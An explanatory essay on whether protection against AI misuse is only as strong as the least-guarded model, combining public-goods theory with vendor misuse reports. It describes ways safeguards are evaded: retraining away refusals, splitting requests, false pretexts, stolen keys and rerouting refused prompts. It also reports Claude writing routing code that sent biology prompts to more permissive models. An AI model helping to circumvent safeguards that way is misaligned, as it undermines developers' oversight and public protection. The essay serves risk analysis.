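# Is protection against AI misuse only as strong as the least-guarded model?

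## What kind of public good is protection against AI misuse?

Companies that build large AI models try to stop people from using them to cause mass casualties, for instance by engineering a pathogen or making a chemical weapon. They train the models to decline dangerous requests, screen prompts and responses, and watch accounts for suspicious use. These measures cost the companies money, but everyone benefits from the lower chance of a catastrophic attack, including the companies' competitors and people who have never used a model.

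Economists call that kind of benefit a public good, and they have theories about when people supply enough of it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked how the separate contributions combine, a question economists had mostly skipped. One careless contributor does limited damage if the contributions add up, but can undo everyone else's work if the smallest contribution sets the total. Several companies now build capable models, so it matters which case describes protection against misuse.

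### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep from others, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) gives an example of each combination of these two conditions, met or unmet. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can fence it off and every barrel burned is gone. A satellite network is a "club good" because the operator can shut people out, but one more user takes nothing from the rest. Ocean fish are a common good, open to all and easy to deplete, and a stable climate is a public good.

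Technology can change where something falls in this scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of radio broadcasts, which used to be a public good because nobody could easily stop a listener from tuning in.

Public goods are prone to free riding, in which people contribute little because others' contributions will provide the good anyway. CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes farmers in south-east Asia who rely on shared irrigation channels. The channels need constant maintenance, but a farmer who skips the work still gets the water.

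In a laboratory game reported in *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) put students into teams of four and let each student keep money or put it into a group project. Every cent in the project paid half a cent to each of the four players, so the team got back two cents, but the student who contributed the cent got back only half of it. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Four such players all contribute nothing, although each would have doubled their money if all had put in everything.

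Protection from a mass-casualty attack fits the definition of a public good well. Suppose a company's safeguards stop someone from making a pathogen that would have spread around the world. People everywhere are protected, the company cannot limit that protection to paying customers, and one person's protection takes nothing from another's. Meanwhile, the company pays for the safety staff and the computing power its filters use, and it loses honest biologists as customers when a filter keeps blocking their questions. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a firm bears the costs itself but cannot capture most of the benefit. The firm does get some benefit, since its own staff are protected too and an attack traced to its model could ruin it. But a firm that considers only its own interests weighs its share of the benefit against the whole cost,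 as the students did.

The public good here is the protection, not the safeguard that produces it. A filter is software that a company can keep secret or sell. Blomquist and colleagues similarly note that the tools for producing AI safety may be excludable or rivalrous even where the resulting safety is neither. So calling protection a public good does not imply that developers must give their filters away.

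### Three ways to combine contributions

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for what each of n contributors puts in, and X for the amount of the public good that everyone ends up with. A composition rule is the function that turns the contributions into X (Hirshleifer's own term was "social composition function"). Economists had usually assumed that X was the sum. Hirshleifer set two other rules beside it:

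- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, uses cuts in greenhouse gases as its example of summation for lay readers. A tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere counts the same whichever country makes the cut.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke against the sea. When the water rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island. If one resident builds three metres high and a neighbour builds only one, the extra two metres are wasted. Croson and colleagues give the everyday example of a meeting that cannot start until the last person arrives.

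His best-shot example was a ring of anti-missile batteries firing at a single incoming missile. One hit saves the city and a second adds nothing, so the city's protection depends on the best shot. This is an approximation, because two batteries that each have an independent 60% chance of hitting together give the city an 84% chance, which is better than either alone. Measuring the city's protection by the best battery's accuracy alone is exactly right only if the batteries tend to miss on the same occasions, and nearly right if one battery is far more accurate than the rest.

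Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, carried the three rules over to computer security, and he shows all of them with city walls. If a city has one wall, its strength may depend on the total effort of the builders. If the wall's height varies, the lowest point decides. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters. Varian also adds a step that is easy to lose sight of. In his model the composition rule F gives an effective level of effort, and a separate function P turns that level into the probability that the system holds. A contributor i who values success at vᵢ and pays cᵢ per unit of effort can then expect a payoff of

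P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ

The distinction between F and P matters for the argument about AI. The weakest-link rule is a claim about F, that is, about whose effort counts. It doesn't determine whether the protection is any good, since an island whose lowest dyke is ten metres high may be safe. Varian also remarks that many systems mix several rules.

Hirshleifer used the typology to study voluntary effort, and he concluded that undersupply tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under best-shot. For AI misuse, the first question is whether the weakest-link rule applies.

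In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks argues that the weakest-link model doesn't apply to the island, or at least not in the way economists had supposed. A resident can build a dyke around all of his own land, on the inland side as well as along the shore. Brooks works this through for a square island split down the middle between two people. Each owner has a shoreline as long as two sides of the square, and the boundary between them is as long as a third side. Enclosing his land therefore raises a resident's building costs by half, but he no longer has to worry about his neighbour's dyke. He may then be better protected than she is, and the lowest dyke no longer sets the level of protection for everyone.

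The objection is a good one, and it shows that the weakest-link rule holds only if people cannot buy the same protection separately. Safeguards on AI models seem to meet this condition. When a developer strengthens the filters on its own model, it does not protect its customers or its country from what somebody does with another company's model. Countries can build an equivalent of the inland dyke, such as a stock of vaccines or respirators, but that protection does not depend on how well developers guard their models.

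Separate companies' models have no physical connection, but an attacker's aims can still make their protection depend on the weakest one. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, which reports an experiment on a game between an attacker and a defender, makes this point about terrorism. One spectacular attack may be enough for a terrorist group to reach its audience and make a government's whole policy look like a failure. Unconnected targets are then like sections of the same dyke, because the group needs to breach only one.

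### What safeguards do, and what "help" means

A safeguard here means any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful work. The most familiar kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain requests. Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that block requests or draft answers that look dangerous. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, which can catch a user who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces. Identity checks restrict the riskiest abilities to people who can show who they are and why they need them.

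How many of these a developer can use depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can use every kind of safeguard, close an account, and repair a weakness the day after someone finds it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads it can run it without the filters, and there is no account to monitor. Refusal training does travel with the parameters, but a person with some skill can train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer cannot recall copies that people already have. (Open-weight models have real advantages too, among them privacy, low cost and the ability of outside researchers to study them.)

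"Help" here means how much the model raises the attacker's chance of success above what they could manage with search engines, textbooks and acquaintances. A frightening answer is not necessarily helpful in this sense. If a model recites a page that the attacker already owns, it has given no help.

Write h for unguarded help: the number of percentage points by which a model without any safeguards would raise an attacker's chance of success. Much of the literature calls this quantity uplift. Write g for guard strength, the share of that help, between 0 and 1, that the model's safeguards withhold. What still gets through is the residual help:

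residual help = h × (1 − g)

In an invented example, an attacker working alone has a 2% chance of success, and a model without safeguards would raise this to 12%, so h is 10 percentage points. Safeguards with a guard strength of 0.9 withhold nine of those points, leaving 1 point of residual help and a 3% chance of success. That is far below 12%, but still 50% higher than the attacker's chance working alone.

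Both h and g depend on the attacker as well as the model. A trained virologist and a beginner need different things, so the same model has a different h for each of them, and h also changes with the weapon they have in mind. Guard strength, g, depends on how hard the attacker tries. A filter that blocks nine attempts in ten may be worth very little against someone who can make a hundred, so its g against that person may be far below 0.9. g therefore has to measure what the safeguards still withhold from a particular attacker after he has tried everything he is willing to try. By that standard, an open-weight model that declines every dangerous question may have a g close to zero against anyone able to retrain it.

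### Three developers, three answers

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, guard their models at levels of 90, 60 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 (guard strength times 100). The table shows the total protection under each composition rule and how it changes if one developer raises its level by 10.

| Rule | Protection now | A adds 10 | B adds 10 | C adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 160 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
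| Weakest-link | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Best-shot | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Dividing the sum by three gives an average of 53, which is on the same scale as the other two totals, and doesn't change whose effort counts. So the same three companies, with the same safeguards, supply protection of 53, 10 or 90 depending on the rule.

Under summation, an extra ten points adds the same amount whoever provides it, so it makes sense to get it from whoever can provide it most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, only C's effort counts until C reaches 60, after which both B and C must improve to raise the total further. Under best-shot, C could raise its level eightfold without making any difference. If A let its safeguards slip from 90 to 60, the sum and the best shot would each fall by 30, but the weakest-link total would stay at 10.

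Attackers' behaviour largely determines which row of the table applies. If attackers use whichever model they already have, the average level of protection is a fair guide to the danger. The minimum level matters more if they search for the least-guarded model.

### The idea in AI governance

People discussing AI governance began using the term "public good" before they paid much attention to composition rules. Blomquist and colleagues collect four international texts from 2024 that use the term or something close to it, each for a different good. A statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice applies it to safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, whose backers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to shared scientific understanding. A Chinese working report treats the capacity to govern AI as the good, and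 a United Nations advisory body applies the term to several layers, including institutions and infrastructure for development.

The paper by Blomquist and colleagues briefly distinguishes the three rules, which it calls "aggregate efforts", "weakest link" and "single best-shot", and says they suit different parts of AI safety. Common standards for safety assessment need broad participation, partly because developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link problems because unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone, much as an outbreak can start in a country that lacks disease surveillance. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) would be a best shot, since one team could achieve it and everyone could then use it.

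This division is sensible, and it shows that a field can contain all three kinds of good at once. But its weakest-link case treats jurisdictions as the links, which is probably the wrong unit for misuse because attackers choose among models. One country can have both a strictly guarded model and a barely guarded one, and once a developer anywhere releases an open-weight model, people in countries with excellent regulators can download it too.

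The choice of unit also affects who is responsible. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could make it everybody's job and so dilute the leading developers' accountability. If the links are models and the weakest-link rule holds, the pressure falls on the developer with the lowest level of protection, which may not be one of the leaders.

We can't tell which developer that is from guard strength alone. If all three models would be equally useful to an attacker, C's is the obvious weak point, because it withholds only a tenth of its help. But if C's model is so limited that it would hardly help anyone, a determined attacker might do better with whatever help A's or B's model still gives despite its safeguards. Does one capable but poorly guarded model undo the protection from all the other developers' safeguards? And how does the answer change when the models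 an attacker can reach differ in how much they help?

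## If models were equally capable, would the least-guarded one set the risk?

According to the weakest-link argument about AI misuse, a person who wants to build a weapon and is refused by one model can try another. If every model could help him equally, he would end up using the least-guarded one, and the better-guarded models would only delay him. The nonprofit FAR.AI states this conclusion in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

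The claim that protection is only as strong as the least-guarded model depends on several unstated assumptions. One is that the models are equally capable, which real models aren't. This section grants that assumption at first because the argument has problems even if it is true.

### From one model to several

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate the risk from a single AI assistant. The developer multiplies the number of attempted attacks, the damage a successful one would do, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Safeguards affect that chance. To measure this effect, the developer hires testers to try to get forbidden answers out of the assistant, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). That grade corresponds to 1 − g,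 the share of the help that gets through.

This calculation has no rival models in it. It compares a world with the assistant to a world without one. To add rivals, let p₀ be an attacker's chance of success without any AI, and let model i have unguarded help hᵢ and guard strength gᵢ. If the attacker knows what every model would do for him and can use any of them, he takes the one with the largest residual help:

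chance of success = p₀ + max[h₁(1 − g₁), …, hₙ(1 − gₙ)]

When all the models have the same h, it comes out of the brackets:

chance of success = p₀ + h × [1 − min(g₁, …, gₙ)]

The maximum over residual help in the first line becomes a minimum over guard strengths in the second only because h is the same for every model. Taking that minimum is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule.

Suppose the three developers from the earlier example now have guard strengths of 0.99 for A's model, 0.9 for B's and 0.2 for C's, and h is 10 percentage points for all three. Residual help is then 0.1 points from A's model, 1 point from B's and 8 points from C's. The attacker uses C's model, so if his chance was 2% on his own, it rises to 10%.

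If A made its safeguards perfect, the attacker's chance of success would still be 10%. If C raised its guard strength to 0.9, his gain would drop from 8 percentage points to 1, and his chance of success would fall to 3%. Ten such attackers would then average 0.3 successes in total instead of one. To reduce the risk further, B would have to improve too, because its model also lets 1 point through.

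C can make this improvement only if its model is hosted. If the model is open-weight, the attacker could still use the old version after C released a better-guarded one, so the 8 points would remain available.

Clymer and colleagues also express safeguards as a delay, which helps explain why g differs between attackers. Suppose an attacker needs ten weeks with an unguarded model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting around the safeguards adds fifteen, for a total of twenty-five. An attacker who gives up after twelve weeks loses most of the model's help, while one who is ready to spend two years loses very little. When several equally capable models are available, only the shortest delay matters. If an attacker can get past C's safeguards in two weeks, it makes no difference that A's would hold him up for ninety.

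Under the strict rule, protection equals the minimum across developers, so adding a developer can lower it but never raise it. In Varian's related analysis of incentives, when contributors face different costs, the one with the highest cost sets the level of a weakest-link system, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows and takes in people with higher costs. Varian finds no such decline when contributors are identical, so the problem is the variation among developers rather than their number as such. As a rough illustration, if each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a barely guarded model, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

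Under this rule, a new model adds no risk if it is guarded at least as well as the least-guarded existing model. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if each new model is judged only against the riskiest one already available, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, eight successive models that each let through one point more than the last would raise residual help from 0 to 8.

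### Finding the weakest model and switching to it

Do real attackers behave like the one in the formula? Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) approach this from the companies' side in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit. They ask when a company could lower its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival's without increasing the total risk of misuse. In the example, A would cut its guard strength from 0.99 to 0.2. Under the strict rule, this adds no risk because the attacker already gets his 8 points from C.

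Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the least-guarded of several equally capable models to set the risk. Attackers must know about that model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using it together with another model. The researchers rate the first two conditions as "questionable" and the third as "unlikely".

They question whether attackers would be aware of the riskiest model, since a model's dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge. An attacker who doesn't realise that an existing model could help him might use a famous one instead. If the famous model's developer then relaxes its safeguards, the attacker gets help that he would not have found elsewhere.

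This holds for attackers who try one model and give up, but someone willing to try several doesn't need to know in advance which is the least guarded. Suppose he picks at random among the three models. If he tries only one, his expected gain is the average of 0.1, 1 and 8, or about 3 points. If he tries two and keeps the better one, it is 5.7 points, because two of the three possible pairs include C's model. If he tries all three, it is 8, the same as if he had known which to pick. So he can make up for not knowing by trying more models, at least while the list of capable ones is short.

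Attackers can also find out more easily which models are least guarded. FAR.AI's public leaderboard ranks leading models from least to most secure. The ranking puts pressure on the developers of the least secure models, as intended, but attackers can also use it to decide which model to try first.

Trying several models can be risky for the attacker, though. Williams and colleagues don't present their list of conditions as complete, and one could add that failed attempts must have no consequences for him. On hosted models the consequences may be serious, since the developer can close his account or report him to the police. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the search as a race in which he may find a weak model, but may also settle for something less severe or attract enough attention to get caught.

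Suppose half of all attackers start with A's model, and A's monitoring leads to the arrest of a fifth of them. That stops a tenth of all attackers before they reach C's model, so the average gain falls from 8 points to 7.2. A's safeguards therefore reduce the risk, even though attackers who move on to C's model get as much help as they would have without them.

Williams and colleagues think switching models is probably easy in most cases, except when the new model needs a lot of computing power or is awkward to set up, particularly when moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one. An attacker might find that move too difficult, or might already be using the model whose developer is about to relax its safeguards. How readily attackers switch is an empirical question, but a simple calculation shows how much the risk depends on it.

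### Attackers who stay put or have fewer choices

Consider an attacker who never searches and uses whichever model he already has. Let wᵢ be the share of attackers who use model i. Their average gain is

h × [w₁(1 − g₁) + … + wₙ(1 − gₙ)]

This is the summation rule with weights. If 60% of attackers use A's model, 30% use B's and 10% use C's, the average gain is 0.06 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.16 points, about a seventh of the figure under the strict rule. C's model accounts for more than two-thirds of that gain, though only a tenth of attackers use it. Most attackers gain very little because they happen to use a well-guarded model. If A cut its guard strength to 0.2, the average gain would rise to 5.9 points.

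The weights here are shares of attackers, which may differ from developers' shares of ordinary customers. If attackers tend to choose the model that refuses least, C's weight will be larger than its market share, and the result will move closer to the strict rule.

The summation rule is right for some harms because nobody is searching for a weak model. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and damage to users' mental health, which grow with the number of people exposed to a poorly guarded model.

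Attackers planning mass murder are probably a mixture. If a share s of them search and the rest stay put, the average gain in the example is

s × 8 + (1 − s) × 1.16

If one in five attackers is a searcher, this comes to 2.5 points, of which searchers account for 1.6. If the attackers who stay put were split evenly among the models, this would be a weaker-link rule, under which every developer's safeguards count but the weakest count most. With unequal shares, a popular model can matter more than the worst-guarded one. In the example, a small increase in A's guard strength does more good than an equal increase in C's as long as searchers make up less than a third of all attackers. However, A has almost no room left to improve, while C has plenty.

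Attackers also differ in which models they can use. A person without programming skills or a powerful computer may be limited to hosted models, and some companies may not serve his country. Each attacker's weakest link is therefore the least-guarded model he can use. Even two people who can use the same models may have different weakest links, because an open-weight model's refusals may stop a beginner but not someone who can retrain it.

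Suppose 20% of attackers can use all three models, 50% can use only A's and B's, and 30% can use only A's. If each attacker uses their best option, the average gain is 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.13 points. Raising B's guard strength from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the average to 1.68, because B's model is the least-guarded one available to half of the attackers. Under the strict rule, the same change would have no effect.

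The table compares these cases. The shares are invented, and each figure is the average gain per attacker in percentage points.

| Attackers | Now | C rises to 0.9 | A falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches all three models | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Everyone stays put | 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| One in five searches, the rest stay put | 2.5 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Everyone searches, but access differs | 2.1 | 0.7 | 8.0 |

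Raising C's level cuts the average gain by at least 60% in every row. The claim that the worst-guarded of several equally capable models is usually the best place to add protection is therefore fairly robust. The claim that A's safeguards are worthless is much less robust. It is true if every attacker can and does search all three models, but in the other rows, letting A's safeguards weaken multiplies the average gain by between 2.5 and 5.

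The table supports "C should improve" much more strongly than "A needn't bother", though it is easy to infer the second from the first.

### Models that are more useful together

All of these attackers end up relying on one model. Williams and colleagues are most sceptical of the condition that rules out using several, because models with different strengths may enable more harm together than any of them would alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that combining models can enable misuse even when each model seems safe by itself. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that even a robustly guarded model can add to the harmful capabilities of open-weight ones.

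Two models can be equally helpful overall but help with different things, so an attacker can gain more from using both than from using either alone. In an imaginary two-stage project, an attacker without a model has a 20% chance of getting through each stage, so he completes both 4% of the time. One model would raise his chance at the first stage to 50%, and another would do the same for the second. Either model alone raises his chance of completing the project to 10%, a gain of 6 points. Using both raises it to 25%, a gain of 21 points, well above the 12-point sum of the separate gains.

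If both models helped with the same stage in the same way, the second would add nothing. Jones and colleagues note that in their formal model, several copies of one AI model help an attacker no more than a single copy does. The benefit of using both models therefore depends on how different their strengths are.

When models complement each other, an attacker can gain at least the residual help from the single most helpful model, and may gain more. Guard strength is also harder to measure, because a developer normally tests its model alone. A model can pass such a test with a g close to 1 and still be of some use to an attacker who has a second model.

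This gives A another reason not to relax its safeguards. Suppose that A's and C's models would each give 8 points of risk at a guard strength of 0.2, but 10 points when used together. Cutting A's guard strength from 0.99 to 0.2 would then add as much as 2 points that the strict rule doesn't count. Combined use also means that stronger safeguards may achieve less than A hopes. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that risks arising from the whole collection of available models are hard to address with safeguards on a model's outputs.

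There is little direct evidence on how much having several models at once helps people in practice with biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier studies typically gave people a single model, and so missed whatever they might gain by checking one model's answer against another's. In their own study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on biosecurity-related problems at a computer. Some of the work was done with internet access only, and some with a range of leading models as well. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

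Yet the novices with models in this study usually didn't beat the best model working alone, and they often did worse. On a molecular biology test, people with access to several models scored 25%, while models working alone scored 49%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, on which the novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

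A trial in a real laboratory points in a similar direction. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and could switch between models or use several at once. In this group 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pooling the results across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have had no effect.

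Neither study had a group limited to one model, so neither can separate the benefit of combining models from the benefit of using any model at all. The results suggest that beginners leave much of the available help unused, and I expect a skilled attacker would get more out of a combination. Both studies used models from 2025, which are far less capable than current ones, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about how much help is available now.

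The size of h still matters a good deal. If each of the three models could raise an attacker's chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, C, with a guard strength of 0.2, would let through 0.08 points. C would still be the weakest link, but there would be little reason to worry about it.

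## Do attackers switch to the least-guarded option?

The weakest-link argument holds only if attackers who are refused by one model find another that will comply. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for offenders switching to another target, tool or method when one becomes harder to use. If displacement is rare, a well-guarded model prevents harm even when other models are poorly guarded.

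In the earlier example, C's poorly guarded model adds 8 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Suppose every attacker tries A's model first and gets nothing from it, then a share d of them switch to C's model and the rest give up on AI. Their average gain is d × 8 points. If A guarded its model as loosely as C does, every attacker would gain 8 points, so A's safeguards remove a share 1 − d of the added risk. Under the strict weakest-link rule, d is 1. If d is 0.9, A's safeguards remove a tenth of the added risk, and if d is 0.25, they remove three-quarters.

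Nobody has measured d for AI. But the companies that run the largest models publish reports on the misuse they find, and some describe what people did after a refusal or a ban.

### What refused and banned users do

The clearest case of displacement between models comes from biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that let dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, use AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic found the platform by investigating a request that its biology filter had blocked in May 2026. The request was for help with a grant application to find mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developers knew that refusals bothered their customers, so they had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model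 the prompts that Claude, Anthropic's model, would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

For those prompts, d was close to 1 without any effort from the scientists. Williams and colleagues raised two obstacles, knowing which model is riskiest and switching to it, and one developer had removed both for dozens of people at once. However, Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and a refusal means something different to a salaried researcher with a deadline than to someone plotting in secret. Some of the work also stayed with Claude, which continued to edit write-ups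 of the chikungunya research that described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that the models mostly gave clerical help. The researcher ended up using the least-guarded option within one company, but got much less help from it than a stronger model could have given. Anthropic cannot see whether the researcher also used another company's model.

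In a political case, OpenAI similarly could not tell whether a user it had refused switched to another model. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was plainly the same campaign, so the refusal had not stopped the operation. The user also mentioned that colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nobody outside the operation knows whether another model or people wrote the final plan. The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme OpenAI found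 on the art site Pixiv had 108. This is weak evidence about the refusal's effect, since many such campaigns also fail with AI's help.

Bans can also move people between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The actor's next known model was Anthropic's, which is also hosted and monitored for misuse. This was a move to a similarly guarded model, whereas the weakest-link argument predicts a move to the least-guarded one.

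OpenAI also says that it increasingly finds people using several models. Much of this is division of labour, which should not count as displacement. One group that OpenAI banned used ChatGPT to write prompts that were apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A Chinese studio that Anthropic banned for running fake dating apps used Claude to hold the conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies for its human staff, and a third to produce the pictures. Neither group had been refused anything when it picked a second model.

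### Users who stay, and users who want the best model

Many users who are refused try again with the same model. Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but he did better when he broke the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development. A firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording whenever Claude refused. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, after being refused, asked ChatGPT for harmless-looking components that he could assemble himself.

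Google has seen users respond to a refusal both by trying again and by leaving. *AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes a user who was refused by Gemini, Google's model, then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got help. The group's earlier *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes another user who asked for code to flood a website with traffic, was refused, and left the session without trying again. Google could not tell whether that user gave up or switched to a rival's model.

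Persistence is different from displacement, though. If a user gets his answer from A's model on the tenth attempt, A needs to improve its safeguards, whereas C needs to act if the user switches to C's model instead.

Some attackers make an extra effort to reach well-guarded models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Other criminals advertised cheap access to Claude and secretly passed their customers' requests to a different model, a fraud that is profitable only if people want Claude in particular. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably in China, that disguised their location to use ChatGPT although capable models were available in China. OpenAI says it cannot determine why. ChatGPT may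 have written better English, or it may have refused so few of their requests that they had no reason to switch.

The most recent official account comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, advises organisations on defending against software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC adds that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

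Open models and illegal resellers are both ways around safeguards, but only open models fit the weakest-link argument, because people who download one are no longer using a guarded model. A reseller's customer often still is, through a stolen key or an account in a false name. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, with his traffic mixed into that of their rightful owners. Bans, regional blocks and identity checks do little against him, while refusal training and filters work as before. Resale therefore weakens the protection on a well-guarded model without moving users to a less guarded one.

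Google's *AI Threat Tracker* has an example of the first route. A malicious program that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine got its commands by querying an open-weight Qwen model on a public hosting site. But this doesn't show that the hackers chose an open-weight model because other models had refused their requests, since open-weight models are also cheap and easy to build into software.

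Counting these cases would give a misleading estimate of d. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical ones. Published cases also leave out people who lose interest after a refusal and people who download an open-weight model instead, and they favour people who stayed long enough for an investigator to notice. Larger collections don't show where attackers went next if the records stop at the ban. One such collection is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques.

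### Hackers are a poor guide to mass murderers

Nearly all of these cases concern fraud, propaganda and computer crime. People who want to kill thousands are far rarer, and there are reasons to expect them to behave differently.

A hacker can test a new model in an afternoon, because he can run its code and see whether it works. If a permissive model gives bad advice, he finds out quickly and tries another. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks for an experiment to fail and then not know whether the advice, the materials or his own technique was to blame. Switching to an unfamiliar model is riskier for him, particularly if he is a beginner who can't judge the answers.

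The penalties also differ. A fraudster whose account is closed can open another, but someone who repeatedly asks how to make a virus more dangerous may get a visit from the police. That risk could make him give up after the first refusal, or avoid hosted models from the start and run an open-weight model at home. In the second case, he would be using a less-guarded model without ever having been refused, so even a complete record of refusals would not include him. Running a model at home takes some technical skill, which hackers have but would-be poisoners may lack.

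Crime also supports a market in stolen keys, because thousands of people will pay for them. Nobody could make a living by selling AI access to bioterrorists, so such an attacker would seem to have to search alone. The chikungunya platform weakens this point. Its developer meant the fallback to please legitimate scientists, but anyone who could get an account would have benefited from it too.

Finally, how attackers respond to refusals on average matters less when there are few of them. If models refuse ten thousand fraudsters and half give up, fraud falls noticeably. If only three people in the world have the means and the will to start a pandemic, the risk depends on whether those three would keep looking for a model that will help them.

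### Hijackers and assassins

For decades, economists have studied how terrorists respond to security measures. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tested whether the number of attacks of each type shifted when governments introduced a new measure, such as the metal detectors that American airports began using to screen all passengers in January 1973. They took quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each type depends on the recent numbers of every type.

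Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors could not prevent, increased. Similarly, Enders and Sandler found that after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them declined and assassinations increased. In both cases, attackers seem to have pursued the same aims by different methods.

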